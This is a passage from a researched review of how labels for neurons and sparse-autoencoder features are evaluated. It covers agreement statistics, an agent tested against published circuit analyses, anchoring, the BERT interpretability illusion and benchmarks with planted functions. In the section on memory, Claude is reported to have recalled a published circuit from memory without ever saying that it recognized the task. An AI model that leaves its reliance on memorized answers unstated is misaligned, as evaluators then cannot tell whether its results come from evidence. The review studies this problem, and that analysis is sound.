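SAEExplainer beat Claude by three features out of 50, too few to settle which is better. The larger gaps are more reliable, and they agree with an automated test in the same paper, in which a model wrote ten texts from each label and the score was how many activated the feature. SAEExplainer also came first and Claude second in that test, on both layers of all three models, and GPT-5 came third in five of the six cases. He and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed with each other. None of the labels came from people,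 so the study shows how useful machine labels are to people, but not whether people would have written better ones.

### Comparing agreement rates

The studies so far have produced many figures for agreement. Here are the main ones, including those from crowdworkers and other annotators in earlier sections:

| Study | Task | Raters compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and colleagues | Write a label for an image neuron | Three crowdworkers with each other | BERTScore | 0.17–0.27 |
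| Hernandez and colleagues | Write a label for an image neuron | MILAN with crowdworkers | BERTScore | 0.31–0.38 |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | Tick images that contain a clear concept | Nine crowdworkers with each other | Fleiss's kappa | 0.395 |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | Tick images that contain a clear concept | Three researchers with each other | Fleiss's kappa | 0.774 |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | Tick images that fit a machine label | Three crowdworkers with each other | Fleiss's kappa | 0.274 and 0.191 |
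| *From Input to Output* | Judge whether a label is plausible | Two annotators with each other | Percent; Cohen's kappa | 92.5%; 0.826 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Rate how well a label describes a passage | People with the fuzzing score | Rank correlation | 0.69 |
| Jin and colleagues | Predict which texts activate a feature | Three people, each with GPT-5-mini | Percent | 97.3% |
| Jin and colleagues | The same predictions, as a score per feature | Three people, each with GPT-5-mini | Correlation | 0.74 |

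The measures in the table have different scales, so the table is not evidence that people agree with GPT-5-mini more than they agree with each other. Kappa, unlike percentages, corrects for chance. A correlation depends on how much the features differ, and BERTScore depends on wording. In the invented example with 30 features, a single set of answers has a match rate of 97.3%, a correlation of 0.67 and, if 40% of the texts are active, a kappa of about 0.94.

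Results from different studies would be hard to compare even on the same measure, because the tasks aren't equally hard. Deciding whether a text about South Africa activates a feature for round shapes takes almost no judgment, while writing a sentence about 15 highlighted image regions leaves room for thousands of answers. Comparisons within a study are safer. In Oikarinen's validation, for example, researchers and crowdworkers did the same task on the same neurons.

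### An agent against published research

Another way to compare people and models is to treat published human findings as the right answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) does this with six circuit analyses. Most parts of these circuits are attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the original analyses, researchers had grouped the parts by role and described each role.

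The best-known task is indirect object identification. The prompt mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to", so the correct next word is "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others suppress attention to "John", and "name mover" heads copy "Mary" to the end.

The last column of the table is a simple baseline, calculated from the published groups. It gives the accuracy of a system that assigns every part the most common role:

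| Task | Model | Parts | Roles | Always the most common role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small | 18 | 6 | 22% |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 | 29% |
| Later years ("from 1732 to 17…") | GPT-2 Small | 12 | 2 | 67% |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 Small | 8 | 3 | 50% |
| Colors of objects | GPT-2 Medium | 27 | 3 | 41% |
| Contents of boxes | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 | 63% |

An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 studied each part separately. It started with the part's attention patterns on ten prompts and a readout of the words the part promoted on them. In each round it proposed several hypotheses, designed experiments and read the results. It could write its own prompts, and could replace the part's output with its output from a different prompt to see how the model's prediction changed. After an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls, it wrote a short description of the part's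 role. Claude then grouped the parts by their descriptions.

GPT-5 judged the agent's descriptions by matching each one to one of the published roles for that circuit. A description counted as correct if GPT-5 matched it to the role that the original researchers had given that part of the circuit. A separate measure compared the agent's groups with the published groups without using a judge.

Haklay and colleagues also tested a one-shot baseline, in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its description in a single pass. The agent and the baseline both did fairly well, though neither consistently matched the published analyses. Surprisingly, the agent did only about as well as the baseline, despite its extra experiments.

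The experiments may still have been useful. The judge had to choose from a short list of roles, and a rough description is often enough for that. For one name mover head, the agent tried prompts with different verbs, three people, and companies instead of people. It concluded that the head works for human names but not for other entities. If that is right, it adds to the published description, but the judge can only match it to "name mover", just as it would match a vaguer description from the baseline.

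### Errors in the published answers

Some of the published roles were also questionable. A 2024 paper had described head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, which copies information from the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay's team then checked 150 texts from a large general corpus and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them.

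Whether 42% is enough to justify the label depends partly on how the label is defined. A head that picked tokens at random from a long text would pick the previous one far less often, so the label describes a real tendency. The label may also fit better on the original task's prompts than on general text. But a reader who sees "previous-token head" will expect the label to be right more than half the time. This head is the only one with that role in the circuit, and if the agent described it accurately and the judge matched the description to a different role, the agent would lose one of its 14 points.

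The box task has a larger problem. Its prompts list the contents of several boxes and then ask about one of them. The original analysis describes 40 of the 64 parts as "value fetcher" heads, which find the right object and copy it to the end. Haklay's team ran 500 examples through these heads. A value fetcher should attend mostly to the correct object and should rarely promote a wrong one:

| Head | Attends most to the correct object | Promotes a wrong object most |
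|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 5 | 90% | 0% |
| Layer 18, head 3 | 89% | 2% |
| Layer 29, head 7 | 28% | 61% |
| Layer 24, head 5 | 17% | 66% |

The first two heads fit the description well. The last two usually promote a wrong object, so a labeler who examined only those two would have good reason to label them differently. The group may still retrieve the right value, because the better heads can outweigh the others. In that case the published label is accurate for the group but not for every head in it, and the judge would give the agent a lower score for pointing this out.

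### Memory or evidence

A model may also have memorized the published answers. Haklay's team asked Claude to describe the indirect object circuit without running experiments or searching the web. Its answer correctly placed 16 of the 18 heads, by layer and number, and added two wrong entries. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit, though less accurately.

This knowledge was hard to see in normal use. Claude never mentioned that it recognized the task, most of its descriptions used different terms than the original paper did, and its results were imperfect. One of the few clues was that the one-shot system used the phrase "name mover" in a description.

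For the box task, Claude said that it didn't know the published circuit, but it guessed a mechanism broadly like the published one. A competent researcher could probably do the same, because any mechanism for the task has to connect each object to its box, find the box in question and retrieve the object. So a system can get credit for a plausible guess even when it hasn't memorized the answer.

To find out how much the systems relied on evidence, Haklay's team gradually corrupted the experimental results for the indirect object task. They mixed each real result with a randomly shuffled version:

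result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the results are real, and at α = 1 they are entirely shuffled. Accuracy fell substantially for both systems once α exceeded 0.7, so they must have been using the evidence. If Claude had been reciting the paper, shuffling the results wouldn't have lowered its accuracy, particularly since the agent's instructions include the layer and number of the head.

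Below that level, accuracy barely changed, which is harder to interpret. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on the right name. At α = 0.7, that name keeps about 24%, while shuffling creates a false peak of about 56% somewhere else. One prompt would be misleading, but across ten prompts the false peaks fall in different places, while the smaller true peak is always on the right name. Claude could have found the pattern this way, or it could have used its memory to choose between the peaks. The test can't distinguish these explanations, and it covers only one of the six tasks.

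### Comparing groups without the published answers

Haklay's team also developed a test that uses neither the published answers nor a judge. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model. The team swapped the weights that control where each head looks (KQ), and separately the weights that control what it copies (OV). They measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), and defined the distance between two heads as

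dist(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

The silhouette score measures how well a grouping puts heads that are close together in the same group. If *a* is a head's average distance to the rest of its own group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group, its silhouette is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*). The average over all heads is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and negative when many heads are closer to another group than to their own.

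| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colors of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Contents of boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups score higher than the average machine grouping on every task except colors, where they are about level. This is better evidence for the human researchers than agreement with their own papers, because the swap test doesn't depend on anyone's description. But the machine groupings varied a lot between runs, and the best run of each system scored 0.30 on acronyms, well above the published groups' 0.16, though picking the best of many runs by their silhouette scores favors the machines.

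The test applies only to groups of attention heads, and it doesn't check their labels. A system could group the three name mover heads correctly, score well, and still give a wrong description of what they do.

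## Experiments that change what the labeler sees

Labelers who see only striking examples will usually write narrow labels. Even when they see the full range, they can anchor on the first or most striking examples, adjust too little to the rest, and still write a narrow label. More varied examples would fix the lack of evidence but not the anchoring. To tell the two causes apart, researchers have to show the same labeler different evidence and check whether the label changes.

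Take the invented feature for postponed events, whose ten strongest passages are all about travel:

| Passages shown | An anchored labeler writes | A labeler who weighs every passage writes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten about travel | "delays to trains and flights" | "delays to trains and flights" |
| Five about travel, then five about weddings and court hearings | "delays to trains and flights" | "moving an event to a later time" |
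| The same ten in reverse order | "rescheduled weddings and hearings" | "moving an event to a later time" |

Both labelers write the same label when they see only travel passages. If adding passages about weddings and hearings changes the label, the labeler had lacked evidence. If the label stays the same, anchoring is one explanation, but the labeler may also have failed to see what a wedding and a train have in common. Reversing the order of the passages helps to distinguish these explanations, because only an anchored labeler should then write a different label.

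### Strong examples and the whole range

In its 2024 experiments, EleutherAI kept Llama 3 70B as the explainer and varied the passages it received. Some labels came from the 10, 20 or 40 passages that activated the feature most strongly, and others from 20 or 40 passages drawn from the top 200. A third set came from 10, 20 or 40 passages drawn at random from all those that activated the feature. A mixed condition combined 20 passages from the top 200 with 20 from the whole range.

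For SAE features of GPT-2, labels based only on the passages that activated a feature most strongly were too narrow. They scored worse on detection and fuzzing than labels based on the whole range of activations. The gap came from weaker activations, where the broader labels did better. EleutherAI noted that this was expected because the test passages also came from the whole range. A test that used only the strongest passages might well have favored the narrow labels.

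The comparison therefore shows that labels depend on the evidence, but it can't detect anchoring, because the explainer that wrote the narrow labels had seen nothing that contradicted them. The mixed condition is a better test, since an anchored explainer should write much the same label from the mixture as from the strongest passages alone. EleutherAI doesn't discuss this condition separately, and the result would be hard to interpret anyway. At least half of the mixture consists of strong passages, so an explainer that isn't anchored could reasonably give them the most weight. Scores also vary between random draws of examples, so a small difference could be due to chance.

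Paulo and colleagues later found that broad sampling also has drawbacks. They showed the explainer 40 passages per feature, with the activation strengths written after each one. Labels from randomly sampled passages covered more of the activation range but sometimes described the strongest passages less well. Taking passages from each tenth of the range could produce labels too broad to be meaningful. For the invented feature, such a label might be "words about time". Detection scores barely penalize this breadth because they are biased toward recall.

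An anchored explainer should have kept describing the strongest passages, which it could identify, and ignored the weak ones. These explainers instead seem to have made their descriptions too broad, so as to cover everything. The pattern is evidence against strong anchoring in this setting, although Paulo and colleagues didn't design the comparison to test for it.

### More information and step-by-step reasoning

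EleutherAI also gave the explainer the activation strengths and a list of the tokens that the feature promotes (makes more likely). It also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in steps before answering. The explainer first listed up to five interesting tokens, then described what the passages had in common, listed the promoted tokens and wrote the label.

None of this significantly improved the scores for GPT-2 or a Llama model. EleutherAI reported that the explainer tended to overthink and focus on irrelevant details, which made its labels vague. It suspected that this was partly due to the explainer's size and to quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. A stronger explainer might make better use of the same material.

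Anchoring doesn't seem to be the main problem, although starting with a few interesting tokens could encourage it. Anchoring on one of those tokens should produce a label that is too specific, and the usual problem was vagueness. A simpler reason the promoted tokens didn't help is that detection and fuzzing test only whether a label fits the text that activates a feature. A label therefore gets no credit for correctly describing the feature's effect on the output.

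### How much the weak activations matter

Sampling from the whole range of activations makes sense only if the weak ones are worth describing. EleutherAI observed that weak activations tend to be less related to what an SAE feature seems to represent. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and stronger activations were also easier to describe precisely.

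A label that covers only strong activations could thus miss most of the times a neuron is active and still describe most of its influence. But this doesn't justify labeling from only the ten or twenty strongest passages. Over 10 million tokens, the top 3% of a neuron's activations would be 300,000 tokens. The strongest passages may all be about travel even if weddings and hearings are common in the rest of that 3%. They also leave out the negative extreme.

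### One neuron, three meanings

A label can also depend on where the examples come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, one for each neuron in its final layer. They looked for patterns in the ten sentences from each of four collections of text that most strongly activated a neuron.

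The top sentences for neuron 221 from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and reported historical events, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each pattern looks convincing to someone who hasn't seen the others. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

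The team also included two controls. One consisted of top sentences for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons. The other consisted of sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set of ten, knowing which collection it came from but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random. The last column of the table adds a kappa calculated from the published counts, assuming that the two annotators were equally inclined to find patterns:

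| Sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | Annotators split | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 0.70 |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | −0.10 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 0.14 |

The random directions looked just as meaningful as the neurons. The annotators agreed on 82% of them, but they found patterns so often that they would agree at least that often by chance. The samples are small, and the annotators only had to agree that there was a pattern, not on what it was. The six annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, finding from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction across all the sets they judged.

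Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the result to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences get similar numbers, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the group at the far end changes with the collection. Since annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences, imagination doesn't explain most of the result. They were often right about what the ten sentences had in common, but it was a mistake to assume that the neuron represented it.

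Unusual sentences add to the problem. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the others supplied 48% of the top activations, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric accounted for 56 of them. But the illusion persisted when the team removed the most distant 1% or even 10% of questions.

Some directions did have a stable meaning. The team divided each neuron's activations into five bands and checked whether a given word became steadily more common, or steadily less common, from one band to the next. This happened for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs in a single collection but for only 1.9% in all four, which is still far more than chance would produce. A label based on one collection is therefore much more likely to describe that collection than the model as a whole.

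This is the human counterpart of EleutherAI's experiment, and it has the same limitation. It shows that people's descriptions follow the evidence, but not that people cling to a first impression. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave up the song interpretation once they saw the Wikipedia sentences. To test for anchoring, researchers would need to have one group of annotators label the Quora sentences, then see the Wikipedia sentences and give a revised label, while another group saw the two sets in the opposite order.

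### Broader text and random controls

Shone and Dunlap say the finding helped turn researchers away from neurons. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons closely tied to predicting a particular next token are less vulnerable to the illusion, because they should behave the same way in any context. Its experiments also used prompts from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixture of text collections. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

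Whether an SAE feature activates at all, and so can be labeled from its activations, can depend on the choice of text. Paulo and colleagues ran a large SAE for Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens of web text in chunks of 256 tokens. On average, 15% of the features in a layer never activated. The share fell to 5% with chunks of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE. With text from the Pile, which is closer to the training data, it was 1% even in short chunks. A feature that activates only in long passages or in one kind of document can therefore seem dead if the labeler's sample lacks such text.

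Random controls like those in the BERT study are still useful for newer methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points to growing evidence that several methods, including SAEs, can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics seemed to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its labels look as good as a trained network's, plausibility is not evidence that the trained network's labels describe something it learned.

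### Experts who see a machine's suggestion

A labeler might also anchor on someone else's label. This matters because reviewing a model's suggestions takes a person less work than labeling from scratch. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of review to sort SAE features into categories such as "negative behaviors" and "causal reasoning". GPT-4o proposed candidate categories for each feature. Two experts, shown both the activating text and GPT-4o's proposals, then chose a category, and a third expert settled disagreements.

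The two experts worked independently of each other and agreed on 84.2% of the features, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. But both read the same suggestions from GPT-4o. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which was about 25% here, but it can't correct for any agreement that arose from those shared suggestions.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each expert accepts GPT-4o's suggestion without question for a share *a* of the features and judges the rest alone. Suppose also that an expert's own judgment matches the other expert's at a rate *r*, and matches GPT-4o's suggestion at the same rate. Then

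agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*²)*r*

Each row of the table would produce the reported 84.2%:

| Agreement without suggestions (*r*) | Suggestions each expert accepts without question (*a*) |
|---|---|
| 84% | 0% |
| 70% | 69% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 25% | 89% |

The published figures fit all four rows, though the last is unlikely because it would mean that experts working alone do no better than chance. A rise in agreement wouldn't prove anchoring either, because a good suggestion could help both experts notice the right pattern. Knowing how often each expert chose GPT-4o's category would help. If the experts often rejected it and still agreed with each other, the suggestions couldn't explain their agreement.

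A direct test would randomly assign features to three conditions, in which experts see the evidence alone, with GPT-4o's suggestion, or with a deliberately wrong suggestion. It would demonstrate anchoring if the wrong suggestions pulled the experts' labels toward them. Experts could also write down a label before seeing the suggestion, which would show how often they change it and whether the changes improve it.

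The main experiments by Mai and colleagues give a reason to check GPT-4o's suggestions. In one task, people and models read ambiguous stories, such as one in which a boss and a coworker exchange many emails the day before the narrator is refused a promotion. They then rated how likely the events were to be connected, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant "uncertain". People's ratings averaged 4.34 and GPT-4o's averaged 5.89. GPT-4o's average fell to 2.60 when the story contained evidence against a connection and rose to 6.71 when it contained direct evidence for one.

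So GPT-4o did respond to the evidence, but it reported connections too readily when the evidence was unclear. If it does the same with features, it will propose categories for some that have none. The experts could still answer "Uncategorized", but only by rejecting its suggestion. Judging office emails is very different from labeling features, and Mai and colleagues didn't test whether the tendency carries over.

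### What activating text leaves out

Even an unbiased labeler can fail if the examples don't contain the answer. EleutherAI found such a case in the classifier that Marks and colleagues had trained to recognize people's professions. Feature L4_12420 was active on function words and punctuation, and the tokens just before them had nothing in common. The explainer could only label it "Various function words and punctuation marks". After it received the tokens that the feature promotes, including "her", "she" and "herself", it correctly changed its explanation to pronouns for a female subject.

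The explainer changed its first answer as soon as it got better evidence, whereas an anchored labeler would have resisted the change. This is a weak test of anchoring because the first answer was hardly an explanation. A plausible but wrong first label, such as the song interpretation of neuron 221, would be harder to give up.

The corrected label is hard to score, because a scorer would have to predict where the model is about to write a pronoun. The "reputation" feature that Paulo and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9B has the same problem. It is active where the next word is likely to concern reputation, and its detection score was only 0.6. Paulo and colleagues point out that a labeler who looks at the output needs only to notice a simple pattern in the words, while one who looks at the input has to reconstruct much of the model's reasoning up to that point.

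One neuron adds "John" both in passages about the password cracker John the Ripper and in passages about the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap explain that each neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that carries information from layer to layer. A reader who sees only the passages has to guess what they have in common, while a readout of the vector shows the name directly.

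The sign of the activation matters too. This neuron has a gate that controls what it passes on, and the gate is open only when the activation is negative, so the neuron adds "John" by subtracting its vector. If a researcher sorted passages from the highest activation down, the "John" passages would be at the bottom of the list, and the researcher would probably never look at them. For their safety experiments, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by combining top-activating passages and automated descriptions with readouts of the output.

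### Labels based on the output

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) compared labels based on inputs with labels based on outputs. Both kinds came from the same explainer, GPT-4o mini, so differences between them should come from the evidence it was given. In one example, a feature is active on text about business competition and makes the model produce words about war. Neither description is adequate alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

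They obtained the output evidence in two ways. The first, VocabProj, needs no text at all. If *v* is the vector that a feature adds to the model's internal state and *W* is the matrix that turns the final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then

token scores = *W* · LayerNorm(*v*)

where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step. The explainer sees the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The other method, TokenChange, strengthens the feature while the model reads 32 short random prompts and records which tokens become more or less likely. VocabProj is cheaper, but TokenChange measures an actual effect on the model.

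The study covered about 12,000 features and neurons from four language models and used two tests. For the input test, a model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the team strengthened the feature while its model generated text, then did the same with two random features. A judge model then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

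Labels from activating text did better on the input test, and labels from promoted tokens did better on the output test, often by as much as 15–30%. Combining all three kinds of evidence usually did best. For Gemma 2, the combinations beat the best single method by 6–10% on both tests. The main exception was Llama 3.1, where the best method on the input test was to generate several labels from activating text and keep the one with the highest simulation score.

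The input test is lenient because even a label that is much too broad or too narrow can produce sentences with a higher average activation. Passing it is therefore better evidence that a label contains some information than that the label is accurate. The output test is more demanding, but the effects of the random features used for comparison may have been easy to rule out, so a vague label could pass that test too.

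The gain on the input test seems to conflict with EleutherAI's finding that promoted tokens didn't help. The number of examples may be one reason. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the explainer only five activating sentences when they combined the raw evidence, while EleutherAI's sampling conditions used at least ten passages. Promoted tokens can add more when the examples leave more unexplained. The two studies also used different explainers and scores.

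Some combinations gave GPT-4o mini all the evidence at once, and others joined the finished labels. Joining labels can't test for anchoring, because no labeler has to weigh one kind of evidence against another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also asked a model to merge the labels into a single summary, and this worked worse in every case. A short phrase may be the wrong format for a feature whose inputs and effects differ.

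Output-based labels can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Some SAE features in Gemma 2 had appeared dead because no known text activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues labeled these features from their vectors and used the labels to find text that activated some of them.

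## Tests on units whose function is already known

A researcher can build a unit with a chosen function and then check whether a labeler identifies it. If the unit was built to respond to any postponed event, the label "delays to trains and flights" is too narrow, no matter how many labelers agree on it or how well it scores. For a learned feature, agreement and prediction scores are only indirect evidence that a label is correct. A network with random weights is the opposite control, because it has learned nothing for a label to describe.

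### Planted topics in text

In *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) built 54 artificial units, each designed to respond to its own phrase, such as "sports" or "crime". A unit's activation was higher the closer a text was in meaning to its phrase, as measured by a text-embedding model.

Their labeling method, SASC (Summarize and Score), runs a unit on every three-word sequence in a body of text. GPT-3 then sees 30 of the 50 sequences that activate the unit most and proposes five labels. For each label it writes ten sentences that fit and ten that don't. If *f* is the unit's activation and σ its standard deviation over the original text,

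score = (average *f* on fitting sentences − average *f* on the others) / σ

SASC keeps the label with the highest score. The team judged by hand whether that label meant essentially the same as the planted phrase:

| Condition | SASC | Without the scoring step |
|---|---|---|
| Text related to the planted phrase | 88% | 75% |
| Text from a randomly chosen dataset | 67% | 54% |
| Noise added to the activations | 68% | 46% |

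The noise was three times the normal variation in activation, but it affected only the step where GPT-3 proposed labels. The scoring step used clean activations, which probably explains why scoring helped most in that condition. Atkinson and Feucht note that the text came from the same collection of datasets as the planted phrases, so even the result with randomly chosen text may be too high.

The share of correct labels fell from 88% to 67%, but BERTScore fell only from 0.71 to 0.64. BERTScore, the measure of agreement between Hernandez's crowdworkers, would therefore have understated the drop.

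Some of SASC's wrong labels were close, such as "negative language and criticism" for a unit that responds to derogatory text. Others missed the pattern entirely, with "language" for the "ungrammatical" unit and "art and expression" for the "subjective" unit. Three words are often too few to show a grammatical error or an opinion, although Singh and colleagues note that some units may also have represented their phrases badly.

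The team then compared SASC's labels with 31 that earlier researchers had published for features of BERT. SASC's label scored higher in 19 of the 31 cases (61%). If the two kinds of label were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. SASC also had an advantage because it had chosen its labels by maximizing this score.

The researchers called one feature a "repetitive structure detector", while SASC's label for it was "versions or translations". They called another "Unit exchange with parentheses", and SASC's label was "names of places, people, or things". Nobody knows the right answers for BERT, but SASC's failure on "ungrammatical" is a reason to suspect that its labels miss the form of the text here too.

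### Exceptions that labelers missed

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) planted a wider range of functions in their benchmark, *FIND*. Of its 2,275 functions, 1,000 take numbers, 1,000 take strings of letters, and 275 are instructions that a language model, Vicuna-13B, follows. In 200 of these instructions, Vicuna responds to words about one topic, such as road transport, or about either of two topics. In the other 75, it applies a rule, such as naming a country's capital. Fifty of those rules have an exception, such as returning "undefined" for any country in South America.

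The labeler could run a function on inputs of its choice before describing it. For Vicuna's functions, the team also tried supplying ten inputs, two of which fit the function, with or without the chance to run more. These are GPT-4's success rates:

| Function | Test | Own inputs | Supplied inputs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Labeler's code gives nearly the right outputs | 33% | – | – |
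| Strings | Labeler's code gives exactly the right outputs | 23% | – | – |
| Strings | Description identifies the right example | 82% | – | – |
| Topics | Description identifies the right example | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Rules | Description identifies the right example | 78% | 74% | 92% |

A judge model tested the descriptions by trying to pick the matching example out of three, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Overall, GPT-4 failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately when it had to find its own inputs.

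For topics, the problem was mostly a lack of evidence. Models tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a unit for arachnids or *The New York Times*. Two relevant words raised GPT-4's score from 56% to 89%.

More evidence may not have been enough to reveal the exceptions. GPT-4 almost always missed them, although it was told to describe any inputs that broke the usual rule. Schwettmann and colleagues suspect that it tried too few inputs. That could explain the South American case, since only about 6% of countries are in South America and ten random countries would include none about half the time. But other exceptions covered all herbivores, all female politicians or all books written before 1900, and ten varied inputs would almost certainly include some of these. GPT-4 may instead have taken "undefined" to mean that the function didn't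 know the answer, or Vicuna may not have applied the exception reliably.

Missing an exception lowered a description's score very little, because only two of the ten test items for such a function came from the exception and the wrong choices came from unrelated functions. Descriptions of rules with exceptions even scored slightly higher than descriptions of rules without them. On the string functions, 82% of GPT-4's descriptions passed this easy test, but only 23% of its programs reproduced the function. A description can therefore pass while missing a lot of detail, although some of the gap may come from coding errors.

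People took part in FIND only as judges, so the benchmark can't show whether they would have found the exceptions. According to Schwettmann's team, OpenAI's earlier project, from 2023, included 19 synthetic "neuron puzzles" with a human baseline supplied by one person. That set is too small to support a firm comparison between people and models.

### People and an agent on synthetic image neurons

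The original evaluation of MAIA, the agent that runs its own experiments on image neurons, included human labelers. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) built 85 synthetic neurons from an object detector. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes, and others to either of two, such as trucks or trains. A third group responds to one concept only if another is present, such as a dog if there is also a leash. Each neuron's activation is the detector's confidence that the concept is present.

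MAIA ran on GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Eight interpretability researchers used the same tools to label a quarter of the neurons. Crowdworkers then saw a neuron's true label and two proposed labels, and chose the better match. They preferred MAIA's labels to those of MILAN, the older captioning model, 73% of the time, and the researchers' labels to MILAN's 83% of the time. MILAN did worse in both comparisons even though the planted concepts came from crowdworker-written labels that the same research group had used to train it.

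MAIA beat the researchers 53% of the time, which is best treated as a tie. Ten crowdworkers judged each of about 21 neurons (a quarter of the 85), giving some 210 judgments, so the margin of error should be about seven percentage points, far more than the 0.1 points the paper reports. The other two results slightly favor the researchers, who beat MILAN by more than MAIA did, though MAIA's margin probably comes from a larger set of neurons.

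Having crowdworkers choose between labels also wastes much of the benefit of knowing the answer, because a preference rate doesn't measure how often the winning label was correct. In one example from the paper, the true label is "tail" and the proposed labels are "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". The first is clearly closer, but it leaves out smooth tails.

MAIA also showed what looks like anchoring, which Rott Shaham and colleagues call confirmation bias. When it generated an image that activated a neuron more strongly than any of the real photographs, it sometimes treated that image as defining the neuron. In one case it generated an underwater scene, stopped experimenting and wrote a label specific to that scene. Unlike the explainers that wrote narrow labels from narrow examples, MAIA could have run more tests. As a partial safeguard, MAIA can have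 a fresh copy of GPT-4V describe the images without access to the earlier experiments. Rott Shaham and colleagues don't measure how often the bias occurs or how much the safeguard helps.

### Functions that are easy to put into words

Researchers usually plant functions that they can state in a short phrase. SASC assumes that such a phrase exists, and MAIA's synthetic neurons are limited to things that an object detector can find. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't imitate a neuron for edges, or one for the wheel-and-spoke pattern that flower petals share with bicycle wheels. If Cammarata is right that the cats-and-cars neuron detects V-shaped outlines, that neuron would also be hard to imitate. OpenAI suggests that some neurons may represent concepts that people have no words for.

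Real features are therefore probably harder to label than planted ones, given equally good examples. Schwettmann's team describes FIND as a test of abilities a labeler needs, but not as proof that the labeler will produce useful labels on real models.

The success rates also come from older models (GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4V), and current models might do much better. The tools are still in use. *AnyBottle* (2026), for example, labels visual concepts with a version of MAIA that runs up to 25 rounds of experiments. But several newer evaluations use a reference answer instead of a planted function, and the reference answer may itself be wrong.

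*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), for example, treats Neuronpedia's labels as correct and uses GPT-4.1 mini to rate how similar a new label is. He and colleagues' results suggest that many of Neuronpedia's default labels are imprecise, so a model could get a high rating by repeating a vague label. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) compares AI agents with SAE features that experts selected for concepts such as "cat". The experts' features had an advantage because the experts selected them using the evaluation texts, which the agents couldn't see.

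Other recent tests have known answers, but the answers have no meaning in words. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a synthetic model with 16,384 random directions as its true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) mixed 3,200 random directions into artificial activations, with some directions active far more often than others. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them the most frequent ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. So a label can describe an SAE feature perfectly even if the feature matches nothing the network uses.

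### Labels for random networks

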